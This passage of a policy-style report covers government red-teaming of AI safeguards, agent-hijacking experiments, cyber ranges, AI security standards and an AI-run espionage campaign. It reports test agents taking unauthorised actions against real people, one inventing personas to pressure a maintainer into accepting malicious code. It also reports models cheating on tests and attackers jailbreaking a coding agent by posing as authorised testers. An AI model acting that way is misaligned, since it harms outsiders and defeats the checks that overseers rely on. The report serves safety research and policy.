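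UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Several concerned universal jailbreaks, which are methods that defeat a safeguard across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI gives no success rates or repair times for this part of the work. UK AISI judged that the full system was substantially stronger by the end. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques. They also set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned real attackers before they found one.

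Both government teams tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a system for detecting and blocking jailbreaks, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers received models with every level of protection from none to full, design documents, known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores as they attacked. The scores are especially useful because a tester can see how close a failed attack came to working. Anthropic doesn't give success rates or repair times either.

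The companies' responses varied with the kind of weakness:

| Weakness | Company | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws that became usable in combination with agent hijacking | OpenAI | Fixed within one business day |
| Universal jailbreaks that got past the monitoring system | OpenAI | Improved the monitors and measured them against these attacks |
| Product settings that let harmful material in or out without moderation | OpenAI | Changed the settings |
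| Prompt injection against the classifiers | Anthropic | Patched |
| Harmful requests in disguised form | Anthropic | Improved detection |
| A universal jailbreak that exposed a weakness in the overall design | Anthropic | Restructured the safeguards |

The last row is probably the most valuable, because Anthropic decided that the whole class of attacks needed a different design rather than just a block on that one jailbreak.

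These results don't show how easily an outsider could have done the same, because outsiders don't get live classifier scores or immunity from bans. They also don't show that the safeguards stayed strong. In spring 2026, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that took six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking how well the final version worked.

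### Experiments on agent hijacking

CAISI has published more of its own data on hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which first appeared in January 2025, used AgentDojo, a free test developed at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates the use of agents in office work, travel, Slack and banking. The agent gets a legitimate task and comes across a hostile instruction in the data it reads. The hijacking succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's task.

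The agent ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some of the office tasks and testing them on others, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though they weren't designed for them. The model's good score had mostly measured its resistance to attacks that were already public.

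CAISI also tested five specific attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt each, and 80% with 25 attempts each. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so repetition helped a lot in some cases and hardly at all in others.

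The average also counts the harmless email and the malicious program equally. A developer should care much more about the program, which had a high success rate and could let the attacker do almost anything on the customer's computer. Attempts to steal and delete the customer's files succeeded less often, but CAISI argues that the damage would be serious enough to justify defending against them.

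*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later and much larger experiment, a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Staff of CAISI, UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

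The models differed sharply in how often they failed, and the more capable ones weren't consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A developer with limited time could therefore start by testing the attacks that have beaten the most robust competing model.

Models have since become much harder to hijack, at least in their developers' own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of automated attacks through outside content, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. But attackers can try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. CAISI's experiment suggests that attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be a good deal lower. It could also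 be higher for an attacker who studies the model and adapts, as the CAISI and UK AISI red-teamers did.

### Attacks on simulated networks

UK AISI also measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Its simpler tests are 95 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website, at four levels of difficulty. UK AISI says no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a year later, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of expert-level tasks on average and Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 68.6%.

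A real intrusion requires many such steps in the right order. UK AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with planted weaknesses that an attacker must exploit in sequence. The model starts with access to the network and works without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company's network. Another, "Cooling Tower", is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

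In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both ranges. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10, but with so few attempts, luck could easily explain the difference between the two models. The Cooling Tower result is more informative because the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI had tested a few weeks earlier had never finished that range. Government test results can therefore become outdated even while a model's name stays the same.

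UK AISI also estimates the length of the tasks that the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that faster trend. The test also had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest every time.

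It did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. UK AISI sets this limit low to compare models over time. It allows up to 100 million tokens on the ranges, and thinks the models would probably do even better with more.

This is why a test result gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) puts it. A model that completes an attack certainly has the ability, but one that fails may just have needed more computing power, better tools or another week of testing.

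However, the scores may not predict how models would perform in real attacks. The ranges have no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, according to UK AISI, so a model that succeeds there might quickly get caught in a well-defended company. UK AISI also reported in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests, so testers have to read what a model did before they can trust its score.

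### When a test reached the real internet

Later that month, agents in a UK AISI test took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of seven models on two ranges, and the actions occurred in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

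In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete by legitimate means, but the agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too. The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, and staff shut everything down within about an hour.

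Irregular, a private tester, had a similar problem that month. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular accidentally left a test environment connected to the internet, and that a model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of its fictional target.

UK AISI has since tightened its control of internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a test. OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside testers for riskier work. These changes are overdue. Any organisation with access to powerful models without safeguards is also an obvious target for spies, so it needs security close to the developer's own.

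### Using the results

OpenAI let UK AISI switch off one defence at a time, which was useful because a developer can learn most from a test when it knows which layer failed. If an attack gets a model to help with an intrusion but a separate monitor blocks the answer, the developer should work on the model's training and can probably keep the product running in the meantime. If the monitor also misses the attack, improving the monitor is more urgent. If a faulty setting kept the answer from reaching the monitor, more training would not fix the problem.

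Tests of a model's abilities help companies decide how tightly to guard the model and whom to let use it. Based on its own tests and some by Irregular, OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. In Irregular's largest test, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and its predecessor solved 34, but neither beat a fully hardened target. Once OpenAI realised that Astra might be this capable, it strengthened its internal security, including by encrypting saved copies of the model, restricting access to them, and monitoring the model whenever staff used it with tools.

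Comparing a model with others also helps its developer judge how long restricting access will be useful. In July 2026 UK AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, limiting a dangerous model to vetted customers gives everyone else perhaps half a year to fix their systems before attackers can download something similar. UK AISI warns that the comparison may not predict how soon open models will match the more recent jumps in cyber ability.

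### What government testers add

Most large developers have capable red teams of their own, but one reason they might also need the government's is its access to classified information. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state testers are uniquely able to bring national security information into their evaluations, and Anthropic praises their expertise in intelligence analysis and in working out what attackers are likely to do. There is little public evidence that classified information has changed a test's result, though such evidence might have to stay secret. The findings of September 2025 don't seem to have required classified information, and a good private firm with the same access to the models might have found the same flaws.

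Government testers' ability to compare models from different companies is harder to replace. Google won't give OpenAI an unreleased model with its safeguards removed, but both might give one to CAISI. The testers can then run the same attacks on each model and learn whether a weakness is specific to one product or common across the industry.

Government testers are also more independent than a company's employees. In early September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Later that month, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models. Both findings could be right, since the tests were different, but someone who had read only OpenAI's would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

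The testers' independence is limited because they rely on the companies' goodwill for access, which gives them some reason to be tactful. The companies also publish much of what the public learns about the tests.

### What they lack

CAISI's leadership has been unstable. According to Axios, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days, shortly before the May 2026 agreements. When the Trump administration reorganised the centre in 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* said that lawmakers still had to give it "sufficient resources and authority". OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* also calls for a stronger CAISI. OpenAI has an interest in this because it wants a single national system instead of separate rules in each state.

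The testers' workload is growing quickly. Models can use far more computing power than they could a year ago, so a thorough test costs more. Testers must also write harder tasks as models solve the old ones, and read long records of what each agent did to check for cheating. Companies release models every few months and may keep changing the safeguards until the last moment, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5. The 30-day access period under the June 2026 executive order may help, but it is much shorter than the collaboration that strengthened OpenAI's biological safeguards.

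Neither body can force a company to take part. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting UK AISI test it first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI had disclosed only weeks earlier what the previous version did on the open internet, so a check on the new one would have been especially useful. The model was available only to selected American organisations at the time, which may be a simpler explanation for the decision than Anthropic being annoyed by the incident.

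Legal powers would prevent this kind of gap, though they might not produce better tests. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, supports CAISI partly because companies work with it voluntarily. This argument has some merit, since the best results of 2025 came when company engineers met the testers every week, explained how their defences worked and built special versions for them to attack. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it can't easily require that much cooperation. It would be more useful with companies that would otherwise refuse testing.

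### Why these tests say little about theft

None of the tests described so far measures whether someone could steal a model's weights. The testers send a model requests or give it tasks, much as a customer would. A thief would more likely go after an engineer's password, a careless supplier or a forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent came closest to crossing this line, because it found ordinary software flaws in the product. But those flaws put the customer's session and accounts at risk, and OpenAI doesn't suggest that they gave access to its model weights.

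The public descriptions of the agreements cover models, safeguards and products, but don't mention attacks on the companies' own networks. An agency may have carried out such an attack at a company's request, but neither would have much reason to publish the result. UK AISI has published a roughly similar exercise on itself, in which its staff used frontier models over two weeks to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its cloud research platform. They found and fixed several real problems.

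A developer could invite CAISI or UK AISI to do the same on the systems that hold its weights. This would be a modest start compared with the quarterly attacks by intelligence agencies that Nevo has proposed, and the developer would have to trust the testers with detailed information about its defences. But it would provide some direct evidence about the risk of theft, which tests of the model can't provide even if it scores perfectly on all of them.

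## Security standards for AI developers, 2025 to 2026

Testing a model reveals little about whether its weights could be stolen, but a security standard can cover who has access to them and how the company proves it. The first joint government advice on AI security came in November 2023, when CISA and Britain's NCSC published guidelines for secure AI development. The guidelines are mainly for providers of all types of AI systems, "not just frontier models" (CISA, 2023), and cover everything from design to daily operation. According to CISA, the NSA's AI Security Center led further guidance in April 2024 for organisations running AI systems developed by others. It advises them to isolate where they store model weights, for example in a tamper-resistant hardware module. Both documents list good practices, but neither gives outsiders a way to check whether a company follows them.

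### From a threat to a contract

Turning advice into a working countermeasure takes about five steps. Limits on who can copy model weights are a good example because nearly every standard includes some version of them.

Engineers first need a precise description of the threat. "A researcher, or an outsider using the researcher's password, copies a checkpoint to a computer the company doesn't control" is more useful to them than "a spy may steal the model". Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training so that engineers can resume after a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think tank's study of gaps in existing standards, points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. A company that guards only the finished weights could therefore leave dozens of nearly finished copies unprotected.

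The company then chooses security controls. Many American organisations start from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of them. One control, least privilege, gives people only the access their work requires. Another, dual authorisation, requires two people to approve certain actions, which NIST leaves each organisation to specify. An AI developer could specify copying model weights or checkpoints. A control overlay specifies such details for a whole class of systems, so that each developer doesn't have to work them out alone.

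NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) distinguishes the strength of a control from the confidence people can have in it, and testing provides much of that confidence. A tester with an ordinary researcher's account might try to copy a dummy checkpoint to a laptop, then try again with one approval instead of two. The tester should also try the backup system and the debugging tools, where attempts are more likely to succeed because designers tend to put the strictest controls on the main route and forget the others.

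An auditor checks whether the control worked all year, not just on the day of the test, by comparing the list of people who can approve copies with the current staff list and checking a sample of copies from the logs. Sampling is likely to reveal frequent lapses but miss a single theft. If 5% of copies lacked a second approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If a thief made one unapproved copy among 1,000, the same sample would include it only 6% of the time, so the company also needs an automatic alert for every unapproved copy.

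These measures are voluntary until a customer or a government requires them. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contractors must implement SP 800-53 under procurement rules and FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use. If an AI developer sells its model to agencies through FedRAMP, an assessor will examine its access controls. But FedRAMP covers only the service the government buys, so the assessor may never see the research cluster where the company is training its next model, which probably holds the most valuable weights.

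### NIST's taxonomy, overlays and profile

NIST has four main projects on AI security, and only the oldest has produced a finished document. Some got new names after the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", but the older names are easier to recognise.

NIST's AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, helps with the first step, describing the threat. NIST issued finished editions in 2024 and 2025, and on 9 November 2026 it published a draft of the next one, with comments due by 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), which has five authors, including one from UK AISI, sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Knowledge makes a large difference because an attacker who holds the weights can calculate which small change to an image will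 fool a model, while one who can only send queries has to search by trial and error.

According to NIST (2026), the new edition of the taxonomy concentrates on attacks against AI agents and indexes them separately so that other documents can cite a particular attack. It draws on the research literature and conversations with experts, whereas MITRE's ATLAS is built around techniques and case studies. Frontier developers and people who write other standards can use the taxonomy, but it contains no requirements for companies to comply with.

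The control overlays for AI systems, or COSAiS, would help with the second step. NIST (2025) argued that organisations "don't have to start from scratch" because they can adapt the controls in SP 800-53. In August 2025 it released a concept paper listing five planned uses for the overlays: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers (NIST, 2025).

Progress since then has been slow. NIST had hoped to issue the first draft overlay early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline. On 20 October 2026, after the fiscal year had ended, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed only the concept paper and that outline.

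NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026) outlines a general report on method and a first overlay on predictive AI, such as software that helps a bank decide on loans, so it isn't for frontier developers. For developers, NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* proposes matching SP 800-53 controls to the parts of a model that matter most for security. NIST has already identified those parts in SP 800-218A, a 2024 guide to secure software development for generative AI. Developers can use that guide today, but auditors would find a list of specific controls easier to work with.

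The third project, the Cyber AI Profile, mostly concerns ordinary users of AI. A NIST profile applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to one community's needs, and earlier ones cover manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. The preliminary draft of December 2025 covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI in cyber defence, and resistance to attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* quotes two examples of the first, a power grid that balances loads with AI and a customer service department. Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* includes developers among the intended readers, but the examples suggest that NIST was writing mainly for other organisations.

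The draft drew more than 1,400 comments, according to NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026). NIST planned to publish a fuller draft during 2026. In the autumn, NIST's page for the renamed project, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

### Data centres

The fourth project is the most relevant to the theft of weights. In July 2026 NIST released a draft of SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which CAISI helped to write. The comment period closed on 25 September. The draft divides a data centre into four zones. The access zone receives requests, the computing zone contains the chips that process them, the storage zone holds the data, and the management zone is where administrators run the data centre.

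A thief could look for the weights in any of these zones. The storage zone holds them permanently, and the computing zone loads them into the chips' memory. If the software doesn't clear that memory properly, the next customer on a shared chip may be able to read what is left. Distillation attacks come through the access zone, where Guo and Tomlinson recommend recording queries and answers as a first step towards detecting them.

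The management zone is easy to overlook. Most servers contain a small separate processor that lets administrators restart, update and repair the machine remotely, even when the main operating system is not running. An intruder who controls this processor can change the server's most basic software, and the change may survive a complete reinstallation. The Foundation for American Innovation identifies the same weakness and wants operators to treat the management network as the most sensitive one on the site, because a single break-in there can spread across a whole cluster.

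Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because they act on their own and already have access to internal systems. Their suggested defences include checking every user and program continuously, using chips that keep data encrypted during processing, and requiring a person's approval for critical actions. They add that some high-security sites could limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. Such a limit is central to the design of the SL5 standard, but Guo and Tomlinson mention it in only one sentence and don't give a figure for it.

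The draft is still rough. Guo and Tomlinson write that continuous checking "prevents an attacker from accessing or stealing the AI model itself". That claim is too strong, because a corrupt administrator with valid access could pass every check. They leave the building, the power and cooling systems, the staff and the supply chain to a separate project, even though they list insiders and suppliers among the threats. The draft has no numbered controls yet for an assessor to test. They present it as groundwork and acknowledge that AI data centres lack established standards of their own.

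The Foundation for American Innovation reached a similar conclusion in February 2026, after comparing widely used standards with the needs of a site that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The standards included NIST's framework and SP 800-53, the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, and SOC 2, a common type of audit for technology suppliers. The foundation found that they work well in the settings they were designed for, but that none was designed for AI training.

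Network monitoring is harder in an AI training cluster than in an ordinary data centre, which inspects the traffic that enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between chips inside the site, in volumes that may be too large to inspect, and the chip networks have no built-in inspection point. Stopping a suspicious job also wastes very expensive computing time, so managers have a reason to let it continue while they investigate. Outside classified sites, existing standards rarely require much protection against electromagnetic leaks.

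The Foundation bases its argument on the design of the standards rather than on a record of break-ins, so its study shows what an auditor would probably miss, which may not be what thieves would try first. Its fairly modest advice is that developers start from the strictest of NIST's standard sets of controls, document where AI hardware needs something different, and guard checkpoint storage like any other highly privileged system. They can do all this before NIST finishes any of its overlays.

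Guo and Tomlinson's study focuses more than the other on data centres that many customers share. A developer that trains on its own site and serves customers from a rented data centre would therefore need both studies.

| NIST document | Status in late 2026 | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack taxonomy (AI 100-2) | 2025 edition final, next edition in draft | AI developers, evaluators and writers of other standards |
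| Secure development guide (SP 800-218A) | Final since 2024 | AI developers |
| Control overlays (COSAiS) | Concept paper and one outline | Mostly users of AI, with one of five planned uses for developers |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, comments under review | Mostly organisations that adopt AI |
| Data-centre analysis (SP 800-239) | First public draft, comment period closed | Data-centre operators, including frontier developers |

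### European and international standards

ETSI has moved faster than NIST. In April 2025 it published a technical specification of baseline security requirements for AI, drawing heavily on a British government code of practice from that January. By early 2026 it had turned them into a full European standard. The requirements follow 13 principles, from the design of a system to its disposal, and ETSI assigns each one to developers, operators or the people responsible for data. To control access to weights, developers must keep separate environments for building and tuning models and apply least privilege in them.

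By design, both a bank that adapts a small model and a frontier developer could meet ETSI's baseline. ETSI expects developers to analyse their own threats and doesn't set a class of attacker that all of them must withstand, so compliance is weak evidence of how well a company would defend itself against a serious attacker.

Companies can be certified against two main ISO/IEC standards for managing risk. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers the management of AI more broadly, including its effects on people. Under ISO/IEC 27001, a company assesses its own risks, chooses controls and explains why it has left any out, and an outside auditor checks that it does what it has written down. Several AI companies, including Anthropic, hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. A certificate is decent evidence that someone is responsible for access to the weights and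 reviews it regularly, but not that the access limits would stop a criminal group with a stolen password. ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with attacks on AI systems, but it was still a draft in 2025, and because it is guidance, companies couldn't be certified against it.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to the most capable models. Each developer that signs the code must define a security goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the developer expects. Intelligence services fall under the last category, so a developer could in principle leave them out, although it would be odd for a frontier company to say it expected no attacks from states. A March 2025 draft had set the minimum at RAND's SL3, a security level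 that is also aimed at criminal groups and insiders.

Signatories to the code commit to protecting model weights from being copied. They keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, encrypt the weights, and limit access to named people and programs. They review that access at least every six months and run background checks on the people who have it. An auditor with the right logs could check most of these measures in an afternoon. The security commitments don't apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for anyone to download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

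Developers must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the code. Signing is the easiest way to show compliance with the Act's security duties, and companies that don't sign must show it another way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it scheduled the European Commission's enforcement powers over these models to begin in August 2026.

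### The October 2026 guidance on test environments

American agencies can write quickly when they don't have to negotiate with hundreds of interested parties. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) appeared on 16 October, only a few months after several companies' models escaped from test environments that summer. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, so its main readers are frontier developers and their outside testers. Hale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026) lists the guidance's ten voluntary practices under five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

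The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits. Actions that an attacker causes through prompt injection don't count, because someone did instruct them. This distinction helps investigators decide whether to look for an outside attacker or for a fault in the model's training or the controls around it. The agencies also want companies to set criteria for near-misses, which may reveal a weak control before anyone is harmed.

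The technical controls are mostly familiar. Agents should have only the access they need, use approved network connections that staff can monitor, and run on systems that operators can shut down quickly. The agencies ask developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which someone could copy model weights, so limits on copying would help protect against both thieves and agents. They also tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. Security guidance doesn't usually assume that the software being tested will try to get around the rules.

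The agencies want companies to watch the agents and also to check and protect the monitoring systems. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models during tests because there is too much data for people to read. The experts Johnson consulted preferred a mixture of people, technical controls and AI. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls by attacking them before a company relies on them, and that companies keep AI attackers out of any setting where a stray action could harm a critical system.

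The agencies encourage companies to work with independent auditors. Critics told Johnson that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few little-known research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, and should use established security firms. This criticism seems partly fair, because firms that investigate break-ins will know more about networks and evidence, but they may know much less about how a model behaves under test. Large developers can afford to hire both types of auditor.

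Senior executives should personally take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, but only after staff have told them the risks. This would make it harder to blame a junior engineer afterwards. Executives are also under the most commercial pressure to restart, so an outside auditor's opinion would be valuable when they decide.

The agencies left a detailed severity scale for later. NIST is also considering updating its general incident response guidelines and creating new resources for model developers, after a meeting in May with more than 400 participants (NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026)).

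### Criticisms and the case for consensus

Slow drafting is the easiest criticism to support. By October 2026, more than 14 months after the concept paper for the overlays, NIST had not released a draft overlay. At the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete would grow about eightfold in that time, so a standard for agents could be out of date before anyone adopts it. The delay is harder to excuse for guidance on protecting weights. NIST could have written that part first, because a rule that two people must approve each copy doesn't depend on what the latest model can do.

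Developers also have a lot of documents to work through. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance on training data in May 2025, and a year later CISA (2026) and five other agencies issued guidance on adopting AI agents. Even with OWASP's crosswalk between frameworks, a small developer could easily spend more time matching requirements than fixing problems. For a large developer, the overlap is mostly a nuisance. Many of the documents include least privilege in some form, so one good set of access limits would do much to satisfy several at once.

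Most of the American documents are voluntary for private companies. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI may be sincere, but a company that already has a large security team would find such rules easier to meet than a new competitor would.

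Voluntary standards can become regulatory expectations over time. Wiley Rein says this has been happening to NIST's security publications for more than a decade, and advises companies to comment on SP 800-239 for that reason. But this process is slow and works through federal contracts, which may not reach a company's research systems.

The standards' most serious weakness is that they offer little protection against state attackers. ETSI's baseline isn't designed to stop them, and the EU's code requires protection only against non-state attackers and insiders. Guo and Tomlinson mention state-sponsored attackers but leave out the security of buildings and staff, which such attackers are especially well equipped to exploit. The most detailed public design for stopping a top-priority state operation is still the SL5 draft, which came from a non-profit. Negotiation probably weakens the standards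 further, since companies are unlikely to agree to a rule that most of them can't afford. A foreign intelligence service can also read a published standard and plan around it, so some of the detail might have to go in a restricted supplement that the NSA shares with the companies concerned.

Even so, there are good reasons to negotiate and publish standards. Engineers who comment on a draft can catch requirements that would break a training cluster. Customers can compare suppliers, and auditors can learn one set of tests instead of a different one for each company. A common minimum would also ease the competitive pressure on careful developers. The EU's code comes closest to this, but it covers only developers that offer their models in Europe.

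## AI-run attacks and the sharing of warnings, 2024 to 2026

A company that meets every security standard still benefits from hearing that an attacker has just tried something new on a competitor. CISA began practising this kind of warning with AI companies in June 2024. In a four-hour exercise, more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, talked through an imagined security incident involving an AI system. A second exercise, held that September at Scale AI, a data company in San Francisco, had about 150 participants and concerned an attack on AI in the financial industry.

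The main public result was the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, which CISA published in January 2025. It contains checklists of what a company should report, such as how staff noticed the incident and which AI systems it affected. It also explains what CISA may do with a report and how the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the sender. This is modestly useful because companies don't have to work out whom to contact during an attack. However, reporting is voluntary, and the checklists add no new incentive to report.

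Two months later, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (at the time Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed among themselves to exchange information about weaknesses such as jailbreaks, threats such as unauthorised access, and worrying new abilities in their models. In a group that small, members can probably tell who never contributes. But xAI wasn't a member, and the Forum has no intelligence service to tell it what a foreign government is planning.

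In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI-ISAC, which the Department of Homeland Security would lead with help from CAISI and the national cyber director. Its stated purpose was to share AI threat information across critical infrastructure, so it might have done more for banks and power companies that use AI than for the companies that develop it. Seventeen months later, there is little public sign that it is operating.

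### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its programming agent. Over about ten days, it investigated the activity, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and passed information to the authorities. Anthropic disclosed the campaign publicly on 13 November and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

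The group chose about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. According to Guru and colleagues, the victims included government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries.

The operators told the model that they worked for a security firm doing authorised tests, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. They ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing, and connected it to freely available hacking tools that it could run itself. The model then looked for weaknesses, exploited them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)* records, for example, that the model searched victims' internal databases for the accounts with the most privileges.

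Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model's mistakes slowed the operators down. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so someone had to check its results.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic's account contained no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses or malware samples. Without them, other companies couldn't check their networks for the same intruders, and independent analysts couldn't test the attribution. Beaumont also expected existing defences to catch most of the open-source tools used in the attack. Dan Tentler, another researcher, doubted that attackers could get such consistent compliance from models that often refuse other users' requests or give them misleading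 answers. Anthropic also corrected an early claim that the model had made thousands of requests per second; it had made thousands in total, often several per second.

The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic didn't explain how it measured the work. Counting actions would raise the AI's share, since it can send several requests while a person considers one decision. Weighting each contribution by its importance might give the people a much larger share, because they chose the targets and built the system around the model.

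The doubts about whether a model could do this now look much weaker, because within eight months two models had completed UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The complaint about missing indicators is still valid. Anthropic may have given them privately to affected organisations and the authorities, but other companies learned little that they could load into a firewall.

### A year of banned accounts

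In a June 2026 Anthropic study, Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the attack methods and matched them to ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score is the sum of how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Many conventional risk formulas multiply their elements, so a zero in one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that, for example, working malware would still score highly when they had found no victim. The score therefore shows which accounts deserve attention, but it doesn't predict whether an attack would succeed.

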